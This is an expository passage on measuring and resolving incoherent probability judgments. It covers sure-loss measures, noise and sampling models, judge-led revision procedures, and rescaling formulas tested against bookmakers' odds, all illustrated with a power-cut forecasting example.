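A sure loss can measure incoherence only if the analyst limits the bets, because doubling every ticket doubles the loss. If no ticket may pay more than £1, the judge can be made to lose at most 15p. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 that the largest loss under this sort of limit equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the total of all the changes. The judge could become coherent by taking 0.10 off the causes and 0.05 off "no cut", a total of 0.15. If all the tickets together may pay at most £1, he buys four tickets that pay 25p each and loses 3.75p. This equals the distance measured by the largest single change, since he could become coherent without moving any answer by more than 0.0375.

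Hess and Levine define incoherence in general as the distance to the nearest coherent set, but they leave open how to measure distance. If distance is measured by squared changes, the coherent set nearest to the judge's answers is 0.076 away. A computer finds this set by adjusting all five answers at once.

| Measure | Value for the power-cut answers |
|---|---|
| Raw gap, causes against the whole | 0.10 |
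| Raw gap, a cut and no cut against one | 0.05 |
| Raw gap, all four outcomes against one | 0.15 |
| Sure loss, each ticket pays at most £1 | 15p |
| Sure loss, all tickets together pay at most £1 | 3.75p |
| Distance, square root of the summed squared changes | 0.076 |

These figures are comparable between judges only if the judges answered the same questions. Suppose the analyst also asks about three months and the answers total 0.21. The loss with a limit on each ticket rises from 15p to 16p, though the judge has done nothing worse than before. The loss with a limit on the total stays at 3.75p because it depends only on the worst conflict.

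None of the measures in the table takes account of where on the scale the conflict lies. A surplus of 0.05 is a small matter between 0.50 and 0.55 and a large one between 0.01 and 0.06. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) deals with this by treating the answers as prices in a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule, and measuring the profit a trader could guarantee himself. If the answers for an event and its complement are p and q, the profit works out as −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). Three pairs that all total 1.05 then score differently:

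- 0.50 and 0.55 score 0.0025.
- 0.20 and 0.85, the power-cut answers, score 0.0044.
- 0.06 and 0.99 score 0.022.

A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure in the paper, so only the third pair fails. For rare events, a logarithmic measure makes more sense than a raw gap, since going from 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies the probability by six.

A large value on any measure shows only that the answers conflict. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) makes this point about forecasts that change over time, where a difference between today's forecast and the one the forecaster expects to hold later can produce a sure loss. That loss does not imply that either forecast is empirically inaccurate.

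### Noise that does not average out

A conflict between the whole and its parts can arise in at least three ways. The judge's answers may vary at random, so that he would give different figures tomorrow. The wording of the questions may have pushed his answers in one direction. Or he may have taken the questions to be about different events, for instance by counting a cut of a few hours when asked about equipment failure but not when asked about the winter as a whole.

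We might expect random variation to disappear in an average over many answers. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed that it need not. In their account, which they call probability theory plus noise, a person estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the wet ones, but misreads a fraction d of them, taking wet days for dry or dry days for wet. When few days are wet, there are many dry days to misread and few wet ones, so the count tends to come out too high. If P is the proportion he would report without misreading, his average estimate is

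P + d − 2dP.

With d = 0.05, a true proportion of 0.10 becomes 0.14 on average and a true proportion of 0.90 becomes 0.86. These still sum to one, so the complement rule holds on average without any special assumption. But when an event is split into n mutually exclusive parts, the estimate for each part includes its own d, so the total for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d on average.

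For three causes the expected surplus is 2d, so d = 0.05 would produce exactly the power-cut judge's gap of 0.10. Correcting his answers for this distortion gives 0.078, 0.056 and 0.033 for the causes, which total 0.167, and the same 0.167 for the cut as a whole. On this account he believes the probability is about 0.17, which is lower than both the 0.20 he gave directly and the 0.30 his causes imply. The formula describes averages, and one set of answers is far too little to estimate d from, but the example shows that a judge's belief does not have to lie between his conflicting answers.

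The distortions should cancel in other combinations of estimates. For any two events, probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to be zero. Two terms are added and two subtracted, so the total should average zero even if every estimate is biased.

Costello and Watts tested this with questions about the weather on a randomly chosen day in Ireland. In the first experiment, 83 people judged twelve pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold", as well as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". In 49% of cases they broke the rules of probability by rating the joint event more likely than one of its components. Yet the combination in which d should cancel averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, with 66 students, four combinations that should have one d left over averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two that should have 2d left over averaged 48.7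 and 52.7. The account predicts this doubling, which is hard to explain if people use a separate rule of thumb for each kind of question.

The leftover amounts are one reason for caution, because they imply that the students misread about one remembered day in four, which is a lot. In the second experiment, the combination from the first experiment averaged −3.9 points, and another that should also cancel averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts pool the two and get −0.01, but each average is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind it as independent. Treating them as independent exaggerates the precision, because each student supplied nine of them, but the cancellation still looks less exact than the pooled figure suggests. The account also covers only unconditional probabilities, so it doesn't predict how a meteorologist would judge the second day given the first.

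A rival account predicts the same average answers. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suppose that people recall or imagine a few cases and then hedge, because a small sample is a poor guide. Someone who has seen a single throw at a coconut, which hit, does better to estimate the chance of a hit as two-thirds than as certain. A judge who imagines 18 winters and adds one imaginary winter with a cut and one without would on average give the same answers as one who misreads 5% of his memories. The two accounts make different predictions about conditional probabilities, and the second implies that the hedging that makes individual answers more accurate also causes some incoherence.

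### Are more coherent judges more accurate?

If people estimate from samples, those who draw more samples should be more coherent and more accurate. Earlier studies had found little sign of this. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) looked for it in poker, where the true probabilities are known. They recruited 45 people who had never played, 37 with some experience and 186 members of an online forum for serious players. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 "flops" (the three shared cards dealt face up in Texas hold'em) would be, for example, three cards of one suit, two of one suit, or three of different suits. They had a minute for each question, which left little time for calculation. They also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn.

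Each set of three outcomes is a partition, and the incoherence score was the distance between the total of the three estimates and one. Like the 15p in the power-cut example, this distance is the sure loss for tickets of £1. Perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so careless answering alone would make coherence and accuracy correlate if both were measured on the same answers. The researchers therefore compared the coherence of one set of three with the accuracy of another, which gave 30 correlations in each group of players. Of these, 25 were significantly positive among the novices, 16 among the amateurs and 27 among the forum members, and none was significantly negative.

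The forum members were also more coherent and more accurate than everyone else, but expertise does not seem to explain the correlation. It also appeared among people who had never played, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for recent poker experience. They suggest mental capacity or motivation as the cause but measured neither. The correlation was not strong on every measure. When they counted how often someone rated a narrower outcome likelier than a broader one that contained it, the average correlation with inaccuracy was 0.24 for forum members and not clearly above zero for the other two groups.

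Zhu and colleagues argue that some earlier studies were unlikely to detect a relationship between coherence and accuracy. One study asked 125 economists about the risks of prostate cancer and found a correlation of −0.06. When Zhu and colleagues simulated people who estimate from samples, the expected correlation in that design was only 0.09, which a study of that size would find significant about one time in five. A study of snooker forecasts had the opposite problem, because two of its three coherence measures correlated with accuracy even when the simulated answers were random numbers.

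Coherence is therefore some evidence of accuracy, at least for questions like these, but it is weak evidence about any one person. In the sampling model, a judge who learns the true frequencies becomes more accurate, but not more coherent unless he also draws more samples.

### Repeating the questions

An analyst who wants to know why a particular judge's answers conflict can ask again. But as Lindley and colleagues noted, the judge is likely to remember his first answer and the thinking behind it, so his second answer is not independent. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* describes an experiment that disguised the repetition to avoid this problem. The researchers asked the same logical question about different variables and in different subject areas, and asked for the probability that something was absent as well as present. For the power cut, the analyst could ask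 for the probability of a winter without a long cut and subtract it from one, or ask about a second town with the same equipment and weather.

If each answer has an independent random error of 0.03, the gap between the answer for the whole and the sum of the answers for its three causes has an error of 0.06, because it combines four answers. A single gap of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of a systematic gap. Over four rounds, the error of the average gap falls to 0.03. If the average gap shrinks towards zero, the answers were scattered around a coherent set, and their average is better than the answers from any one round. If it stays near 0.10, chance is a poor explanation.

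Some answers are likely to scatter more than others. *Noise in Cognition* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the relative frequency of shapes on a screen, and their answers varied most when they were near 0.5. We would expect this pattern if people drew small samples. It conflicts with the simple version of Costello and Watts's account, in which the spread is the same for every event. A difference of 0.05 between two answers near 0.10 is therefore more surprising than the same difference near 0.50.

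A gap that persists could still come from the wording, or from noise of the kind that pulls answers towards the middle. The analyst can separate the two by comparing single questions about the same event, such as "a long cut" and "a long cut caused by a storm, by equipment failure or by anything else". Noise alone predicts the same average answer to both. Splitting the event into more causes doesn't help, because both explanations predict larger totals for longer lists. A table in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* shows that the hedging model reproduces the surplus when people judge the parts separately, but not the effect of listing parts within one question. To reproduce that effect, a model has to let the examples in the question influence which cases come to mind. The direction of the effect depends on the examples, and *The samplr package* notes that judgments are lower when a question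 names unlikely examples than when it names likely ones. If the judge's answer rises when the analyst names storms and falls when she names sabotage, the wording is affecting him.

The analyst can check whether the power-cut judge had two events in mind by asking him to describe a case that would count and one that only just would not. Some people have explained the Linda problem this way, supposing that readers take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Costello and Watts review experiments that removed the ambiguity by offering that reading as a separate option or by asking for bets. The share of people who preferred the joint event fell from over 80% to between 10% and 50%, so misreading accounts for some of the conflict in that problem but not all of it. If the judge's gap closes once he and the analyst agree on what counts as a long cut, his first answers may have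 been coherent answers about two different events.

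## Asking the judge to resolve the conflict

When a conflict does not come from a misread question, the simplest thing the analyst can do is tell the judge that his figures are inconsistent and ask him to revise them until they agree. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe this as common practice among decision analysts, the consultants who help officials and managers turn judgments into decisions. They don't object to it in principle, but they point out that it doesn't explain why the second set of figures should be better than the first.

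The power-cut judge can resolve his conflict in many ways. He gave 0.20 to a long cut, a total of 0.30 to its three causes and 0.85 to no long cut. Any two of these conflict, so he can keep at most one.

| What he keeps | What has to change |
|---|---|
| 0.20 for a long cut | The causes fall to a total of 0.20, and "no long cut" falls to 0.80 |
| 0.30 for the three causes together | "A long cut" rises to 0.30, and "no long cut" falls to 0.70 |
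| 0.85 for no long cut | "A long cut" falls to 0.15, and the causes fall to a total of 0.15 |

Each row is coherent, and so are any number of compromises between them. Brown and Lindley quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who had noticed the same gap in logic. Logic requires a person to amend inconsistent beliefs "without telling me how to do so".

Analysts avoided the conflict in two ways. Some asked only as many questions as their calculation needed, so that no conflict could appear. Others preferred the more elaborately calculated answer to the direct one, on the grounds that "people can't do probability theory in their heads". Brown and Lindley admit that this second habit fits what they used to teach in business schools. They object that a calculated answer is only as good as the judgments that go into it. To update a probability with Bayes' theorem, for instance, a judge has to say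 what he believed before the news arrived, and how likely the news would have been in various hypothetical circumstances. He may never have made such an estimate, and once he knows the news he may not be able to recover his earlier opinion. If he has often judged such cases directly and learned how they turned out, his direct answer may be better.

### Brown and Lindley's procedure

Their alternative starts from what intelligent people seem to do when they notice that they have contradicted themselves. Applied to the power cut, it goes like this:

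1. The analyst asks for the probability she cares about, and then asks the judge why he gave that figure. He says 0.20, because a severe storm can bring down the lines.
2. His reason contains a second route to the same probability, so she asks for the numbers on that route. As before, he gives 0.50 to a severe storm, 0.30 to a long cut if there is one and 0.20 if there isn't, which together imply 0.25.
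3. She checks for slips, shows him both results, and tells him which changes would make them agree.
4. He considers which of his answers has the most "give", and in which direction, and changes it.
5. The larger the conflict was, the less sure he should feel about the result, and the more reason they have to look for another route and compare again.

The third step helps the judge more than just being told that 0.20 and 0.25 disagree. If he wants to keep his direct answer of 0.20 and change only one number on the storm route, he can say that a severe storm is impossible, say that a long cut is no more likely with a severe storm than without one, or lower the chance of a long cut in a winter without a severe storm from 0.20 to 0.10. He will not accept the first two, so he has to choose between lowering that chance to 0.10 and raising his direct answer to 0.25. He may well see that he gave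 the figure for an average winter when she asked about a winter without a severe storm.

Brown and Lindley use "give" to mean how far an answer would probably move if the judge thought about it for longer. Someone might give 0.5 to heads on a coin toss and 0.5 to Cambridge winning the Boat Race against Oxford, and expect more thought to shift only the second figure. They distinguish this from the effect of new information. If a judge has already gone carefully through the town's record of long cuts, another hour's thought would probably change his answer little, but an engineer's report on the transformer could change it overnight. Only the expected effect of more thought helps him decide which answer to change today.

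The authors say they do not know how much reflection to assume, or of what kind. If they assume perfect reflection, the definition takes for granted the correct way of resolving conflicts, which it was meant to supply. They offer no formula for the best revision and no experiment, and they list testing the procedure as future work. The statistical models that the same two men published with Tversky that year treat the judge's answers as measurements with errors, and do not need him to reconsider anything.

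### What the judge knows

The best argument for consulting the judge comes from a story in the 1978 report about an official at a US agency that was setting rules for nuclear waste. To build a scale of harms, the analysts asked him which ones he considered equally bad. He equated one death with twenty cases of sterility, and the birth of one child with a serious impairment with two deaths. These answers implied that one such birth was as bad as forty cases of sterility, but when the analysts asked him to compare the two directly, he said it was as bad as 1.1 cases.

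He had been thinking of a different aspect of sterility in each comparison. When he compared it with death, he had in mind its effect on the population, which did not seem very serious, but when he compared it with an impaired child, he was thinking of the distress of someone who cannot have children. Once he saw this, he took both aspects into account in every comparison, and the conflict was fairly easy to settle. An analyst who had averaged 40 and 1.1 on a logarithmic scale would have got about 7, which matches neither aspect. This is one anecdote, and it concerns values, so nobody can say whether his final answers were accurate. But people can just as easily have different things in mind when they judge probabilities.

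Brown's work for the US Federal Energy Administration shows why he did not want to leave conflicts to a formula. The agency had to give Congress estimates of energy demand. The analysts had up to a dozen ways of calculating any one quantity, and some of the results differed by a factor of three or more. In a simplified example, one method puts the electricity used for lighting at 2 billion kilowatt-hours, plus or minus 20%, and another puts it at 4 billion, plus or minus 40%. On similar jobs the analysts had sometimes averaged such estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Here that would give about 2.1 billion, plus or minus 0.4 billion. This range is slightly narrower than either original range, although the two barely overlap, and it would be just as narrow if they were much further apart. A person who saw two of his own estimates disagree that badly would become less confident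 and would want to know which input was wrong.

A conflict can also remind the judge of something he left out, such as the town's old transformer. We cannot tell from the numbers whether he left something out or merely inflated each cause. He may be able to say which, although people are not always right about the reasons for their own answers.

### How a revision can go wrong

A judge who wants to finish can make his figures agree with very little thought, often by changing as few of them as possible. If he raises his direct answer from 0.20 to 0.30, he only has to adjust "no long cut" as well, but if he keeps 0.20, he has to reconsider the causes. An analyst who lists many causes will therefore tend to push him towards the higher figure, because he would have more numbers to reconsider if he kept the lower one. Other judges will defend their first answer because they have said it aloud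 and already have a reason for it.

The analyst may even strengthen that attachment by asking the judge for his reasons. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain how an outcome could come about then judge it more likely, even when they know the outcome is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews this work, which covers elections, sports and psychiatric case histories. In one of the studies it cites, people were still more confident in a theory a week after being asked to explain it. The participants in these experiments explained outcomes, which is slightly different from explaining why one said 0.20. But a judge who has just described how a storm would bring down the lines is in much the same position.

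The result is also hard for an outsider to assess. The energy officials needed a procedure that would survive academic scrutiny, and Brown and Lindley concede that informal adjustment would not have. Two judges with identical answers may revise them differently, and the same judge may revise them differently with another analyst. If the analyst records only the final figures, nobody can tell a careful revision from a hasty one, because both produce coherent figures.

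### What experiments have found

There is little evidence on whether asking judges to resolve their own contradictions makes their judgments more accurate. In a direct test, researchers would show judges their contradictions, let them revise, and compare the original and revised answers with what happened. Each available study tests only part of this procedure, and most do not compare the answers with outcomes.

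Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that people's conditional probabilities often broke the rules, and that inconsistent answers became significantly rarer when people worked with a joint probability table. Such a table has a cell for each combination of events. For the storm and the power cut, it would look like this if the judge gave 0.50 to a severe storm, 0.30 to a long cut after one, and 0.20 to a long cut overall:

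| | Long cut | No long cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe storm | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| No severe storm | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The table shows the judge that a winter without a severe storm has a 0.05/0.50 = 10% chance of a long cut. It also shows that a storm would come with 0.15/0.20 = 75% of long cuts, and he can ask himself whether he believes that. The table makes these connections visible, but it also does the arithmetic for him. Their result concerns consistency, and people can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

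People do not seem to repair contradictions unless someone points them out. *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, by Bascandziev, reports an experiment in which 575 adults with little scientific knowledge answered questions before, during and after a set of thought experiments. Their answers during the training contradicted their earlier ones, but those who received no further help did not revise their beliefs. People did revise them when he asked them to reason about what the thought experiments implied, or when they saw the inference spelled out. This supports the third of Brown and Lindley's steps, in which the analyst shows the judge what his answers imply. However, a scientific thought experiment has a right answer to find, and a judge estimating the probability of a power cut has much less to guide him.

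Reviewing answers may do little on its own to improve them. In *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events* (Por, 2013), people judged hypothetical events either by giving probabilities directly or by comparing the events in pairs. More of them chose to review their answers when they had given probabilities directly, but the extra reviewing did not make those answers more accurate. This is only weak evidence against reviewing, because people decided for themselves whether to review, and those who found the task hardest may have been the ones who did. Still, it suggests that an analyst should do more than ask judges to check their answers.

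More research has been done on prompting people to consider alternatives. Hirt and Markman told 307 students about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and showed them how each had answered four questions about taking risks. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the answers did not favour any theory about risk-taking and success. Some students then explained in writing why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others explained why they might make worse ones. Afterwards, all the students estimated the real correlation between taking risks and success.

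| What the students explained | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Risk-takers do better | 0.65 |
| Risk-takers do worse | −0.17 |
| Two different relationships, one after the other | 0.26 to 0.33 |

A second explanation thus removed the effect of the first, regardless of which two relationships the students explained or in what order. Arguing that risk-taking makes no difference worked as well as arguing for the opposite of the first explanation. But the estimates only returned to 0.32, the figure for students who had explained nothing, even though the case histories gave no support for a positive correlation. The second explanation undid a bias that the experimenters had created, which is easier than correcting what the students already believed.

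A second experiment, with 548 students, suggests why it works. The students read about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained a hypothetical result of their next match. Those who explained a big Norwood win then favoured Norwood by 0.58 on a standardised scale, against 0.17 for students who had explained nothing. If they also explained a *narrow* Norwood win, the figure fell to 0.01, even though Norwood won in both explanations. Their memory of the teams still favoured Norwood, so more balanced recall can't account for the change. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise that the result is open, and that they then imagine further possibilities for themselves. In a third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so for the power cut, an analyst would do better to ask about ice on the lines than about sabotage.

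An analyst can also ask for reasons on both sides. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people write down reasons for and against their answers to factual questions, and Hirt and Markman count this among the techniques that reduced overconfidence. But training in a structured method does not always improve judgment. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* compared analysts who had recently learned analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they weigh each piece of evidence against several explanations, with analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method. The untrained group was slightly more accurate and coherent, and unpacking a description affected both groups' judgments.

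### A script for the power cut

The evidence supports showing the judge exactly what his answers imply and asking him for specific, plausible reasons on both sides. The script below does this after he has given his five answers one at a time, with the earlier ones hidden. The analyst writes each answer on its own card.

1. "Before we look at the numbers, what did you count as a long cut? Would one of twenty hours count? Would one that affected only a few streets?" If he had a different event in mind, he answers the questions again first.
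2. "Here are your answers." She lays out the cards in random order. "The three causes cover every way a first long cut could happen, so together they should equal the chance of a long cut. That chance and the chance of no long cut should add up to one. Your answers give three figures for a long cut." She reads out 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20, also in random order.
3. "The rules don't tell us which of these is closest to the truth. It could be any of them, or none."
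4. "What could make a long cut more likely this winter than it seems at first? What could make it less likely?" She reverses the two questions for every second judge.
5. "What were you thinking of when you gave each answer? If you thought about them for another hour, which would you expect to change most, and in which direction?"
6. "Please give me all five answers again. You can change as many as you like, by as much as you like. You can also tell me that you can't settle it."
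7. "What was the reason for each change?"

Small changes in wording would bias the result. "Did you forget any causes when you said 0.20?" implies that the unpacked figure is right, while "Isn't 0.08 rather a lot for anything else?" implies that the packed one is. Writing 0.20 above the three causes makes it look like a limit that their total has to stay within. Reading the figures out in random order cannot remove every such influence, because 0.20 is still the middle value and people like a middle option.

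The remark that all of the figures may be wrong is deliberate. If the judge has overlooked the transformer throughout, all of his answers may be too low, and according to Costello and Watts's account of noise, they can all be too high. Brown and Lindley, however, thought it safe to rule out any value outside the range of the judge's answers.

To find out whether the judge has reconsidered or only made his numbers add up, the analyst needs to ask in a way he has not yet seen. A day or more later, with his earlier answers hidden, she can ask him how likely the first long cut is to happen in each of the three winter months.

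Suppose one judge says that he based his 0.20 on the storms he remembers and hadn't thought about the transformer until the analyst asked about equipment. He raises his probability of a long cut to 0.26, made up of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.04, and sets "no long cut" at 0.74. Two days later, his probabilities for the months add up to 0.27. A second judge keeps 0.20, lowers his probabilities for the causes to 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 and for "no long cut" to 0.80, and explains only that the numbers had to match. His probabilities for the months add up to 0.29, so the conflict is almost as large as it was originally. The analyst should record it as unresolved and not report the second judge's 0.20 as a considered view. She should keep both judges' first five answers, because those are the only ones they gave before knowing what the numbers had to add up to.

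## Rescaling probabilities that do not sum to one

An analyst often cannot go back to the judge, because he has left or his answers are one row in an old survey. To use his answers in a calculation, she has to reconcile them herself. This is easiest for a single partition, where the answers only have to sum to one. The power-cut judge's answers for the three causes and for no long cut total 1.15, so she has to reduce them by a total of 0.15.

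### Three formulas

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the answers, S their sum, and p₁, …, pₙ the rescaled probabilities.

- Division by the sum: pᵢ = qᵢ / S.
- Equal subtraction: pᵢ = qᵢ − (S − 1)/n.
- Equal shift in log-odds: ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)) − c, with the same c for every answer, chosen so that the results sum to one.

The log-odds shift is easier to follow in plain odds, because it multiplies the odds of every outcome by the same factor. The judge's probability of 0.85 for no long cut gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. The factor has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial. Here it is 0.671, which lowers the odds to 3.80 to 1, a probability of 0.79.

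| | Judge's answer | Division | Equal subtraction | Log-odds shift | Causes shrunk to fit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.12 | 0.1043 | 0.0825 | 0.0838 | 0.0800 |
| Equipment failure | 0.10 | 0.0870 | 0.0625 | 0.0694 | 0.0667 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.0696 | 0.0425 | 0.0551 | 0.0533 |
| No long cut | 0.85 | 0.7391 | 0.8125 | 0.7917 | 0.8000 |
| Any long cut (sum of the causes) | 0.30 | 0.2609 | 0.1875 | 0.2083 | 0.2000 |

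The formulas split the 0.15 reduction differently among the four answers. Division takes 0.11 from "no long cut", because that is the largest answer, and 0.04 from the three causes together. Equal subtraction takes 0.0375 from each answer, so the three causes together lose about 0.11. The log-odds shift takes 0.06 from "no long cut" and 0.09 from the causes.

Subtracting the same amount from every answer gives the coherent set with the smallest total of squared changes, provided that no answer goes below zero. If one answer falls by 0.05 and another by 0.01, the squared changes total 0.0026. If both fall by 0.03, the sum of the answers is the same, but the squared changes total only 0.0018. Evening out unequal changes always lowers the total in this way.

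The log-odds shift minimises a different distance. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, his expected penalty under the logarithmic score is higher than it had to be by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Hess and Levine look for the coherent set that minimizes the sum of this divergence over all the answers. For a partition, they show that the log-odds of every answer must change by the same amount. This is because, as p rises, the divergence changes at a rate equal to the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q. If that difference were larger for storms than for equipment failure, the analyst could lower the total by moving a little probability from storms to equipment failure. Both distances come from proper scoring rules, which is why moving to the nearest coherent set improves the score, as the next section explains.

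Division minimises neither of them, but it preserves the ratios between the answers, so a storm remains 1.2 times as likely as equipment failure.

### Which answer to hold fixed

The three formulas do not use the judge's 0.20 for a long cut as a whole. An analyst who trusts that figure more than the judge's figures for the causes can multiply each cause's probability by 0.20/0.30 and set "no long cut" at 0.80, as in the last column of the table. The log-odds shift gives similar values here, but only by coincidence.

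If she instead keeps his 0.85 for no long cut, a long cut gets 0.15, and if she keeps his figures for the causes, it gets 0.30. These are the same results as when the judge himself chose which answer to keep. She could also rescale only the 0.20 and the 0.85, which form their own partition and total 1.05. Dividing both by that total gives a long cut 0.19, and the other two formulas both give about 0.17.

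The chance of a long cut ranges from 0.19 to 0.26 depending on the formula used for the four-way partition, and from 0.15 to 0.30 depending on the choice of fixed point. The second range is the same disagreement among the judge's answers that the analyst set out to remove. Each of these results is coherent, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the judge contradicted himself. The analyst should therefore report his original answers and her method along with the result. Rescaling does not settle a decision that depends on whether the chance is 0.19 or 0.26.

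### What rescaling leaves untouched

Suppose the judge would, after careful thought, give a long cut 0.15 and no long cut 0.85, but naming each cause made him double that cause's probability. The odds of a long cut should be 15 to 85, but his answers make them 30 to 85, and dividing by the sum leaves those odds unchanged. Division would correct the error only if naming had inflated "no long cut" by the same factor as the causes.

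The causes' shares of long cuts can be wrong too. Perhaps naming storms and equipment failure doubled his figures for them, from 0.06 and 0.05, but left "anything else" at 0.08. Storms should then account for 0.06/0.19, or 32%, of long cuts. In his answers they account for 0.12/0.30, or 40%, and that share is the same after division, or after she shrinks the causes to fit 0.20. The other two formulas take proportionally more from the smaller causes, so they move the share for storms further from 32%, to 40.2% under the log-odds shift and 44% under equal subtraction.

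Rescaling by division works even less well when the list is longer. In Costello and Watts's noise model, a judge who misreads 5% of his memories will, on average, estimate 0.9P + 0.05 for an event of true probability P. Suppose that a long cut has a true probability of 0.15 and the analyst splits it into 3, 6 or 12 causes.

| Causes listed | Sum of all the answers | Long cut after division | Long cut after equal subtraction |
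|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 1.55 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Under division, the analyst can triple the apparent risk just by writing a longer list. Equal subtraction does much better here because this kind of noise adds the same 0.05 to every answer, but it still leaves the risk too high. Division is right if every answer is too large by the same factor, equal subtraction if every answer is too large by the same amount, and the log-odds shift if the odds are all too high by the same factor. The analyst can't tell from the answers alone which of these errors occurred.

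Rescaling also does not change answers that already sum to one, so it would not have removed the effect of the longer list on the Stanford doctors' diagnoses.

Equal subtraction can also produce negative probabilities. A guide on the website for R, a statistical programming language, repeats an example from a 2017 article by Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram. Six outcomes have probabilities of 0.87, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, which total 1.25. Subtracting 0.0417 from each turns the last two into −0.022 and −0.032.

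The same would happen to the power-cut judge if he split "anything else" into 0.06 for ice and 0.02 for sabotage. Each of the five answers would lose 0.03, and sabotage would end up at −0.01. The analyst can set sabotage to zero and take the remaining 0.13 equally from the other four answers, which minimises the squared changes without allowing negative numbers. But she would then be stating that sabotage is impossible, which the judge did not say. Division and the log-odds shift leave an answer at zero only if the judge put it there.

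### What bookmakers' odds show

We can use bookmakers' odds to test which formula predicts best, because they provide many sets of probabilities that sum to more than one, for events whose outcomes we know. In one match from the R guide, the odds on a home win, a draw and an away win were 2.05, 3.20 and 3.80. A winning £1 stake on the home team would return £2.05, and the implied probability of a home win is 1/2.05, or 0.488. The three implied probabilities sum to 1.063, and the excess over one is the bookmaker's margin.

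Division gives the home team 0.459 in this match, the log-odds shift 0.463 and equal subtraction 0.467. The three values are close because the margin is small. According to Whelan's *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, division recovers the bookmaker's own probabilities exactly if the bookmaker applied the same margin to every outcome.

Bookmakers often do not inflate every probability by the same factor. Bettors on outsiders tend to lose more per pound than bettors on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias, which researchers first noticed in horse racing more than sixty years ago. The implied probability of an outsider is therefore too high by a larger factor than that of a favourite, and it remains too high after division by the total. In *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, Štrumbelj (2016) found that division produces biased probabilities.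 He also found that the methods differed enough to reverse conclusions about how uncertain a match was, which matters to economists who study whether close contests draw bigger crowds.

The best-known alternative comes from the economist Hyun Song Shin, who assumed that bookmakers shorten the odds on outsiders to protect themselves against bettors with inside information. His formula derives the probabilities from the odds on that assumption. Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities*, showed that with only two outcomes the formula reduces to equal subtraction. In one of their examples, a basketball game with a heavy favourite, the implied probabilities are 0.920 and 0.101. Division gives the underdog 0.099, and equal subtraction gives 0.091. They cite several earlier studies in which Shin's probabilities were more accurate than division,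 and *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) reports the same result from Štrumbelj's earlier work on three-way outcomes.

Their own two examples are less one-sided. In baseball from 1978 to 1989 there was little bias to correct. They compared the win probabilities with the actual results at 26 prices. Division was significantly off at two prices and equal subtraction at three, and chance alone would produce two or three. In college basketball there was a clear bias, which equal subtraction reduced but did not remove.

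The largest recent comparison, *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026), used 90,014 football matches and odds from five bookmakers. It tested division, two versions of Shin's formula, a power method that raises every implied probability to the same power, and a new rule that subtracts an amount proportional to √(1 − q) from each implied probability q. The new rule is close to equal subtraction, except that strong favourites lose less.

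Division had the worst logarithmic score for all five bookmakers. Goto and colleagues' own rule was best for three and the power method for the other two. Division's average penalty was only 0.0002 to 0.0013 higher than the best method's, on scores of about 1.004. Giving each of the three results a probability of one-third would score 1.099, so the choice of method affected the score at most about 1.3% as much as having the odds did. Division predicted the number of draws correctly, while the other methods tended to predict too few. Goto and colleagues suspect that the favourite–longshot bias is weaker for draws than for wins, which a formula that treats all outcomes alike can't allow for. They also doubt Shin's insider explanation, because they found no significant relationship between a bookmaker's margin and the accuracy of his odds, but Shin's formula still predicted better than division.

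Evidence from other sports is mixed. The R guide reports that division tends to be the least accurate method, but Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices*, an analysis of Australian football, concludes that division is the best single choice. A comment in *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market* argues that a newer adjustment, designed for matches with a heavy favourite, does not materially improve predictions.

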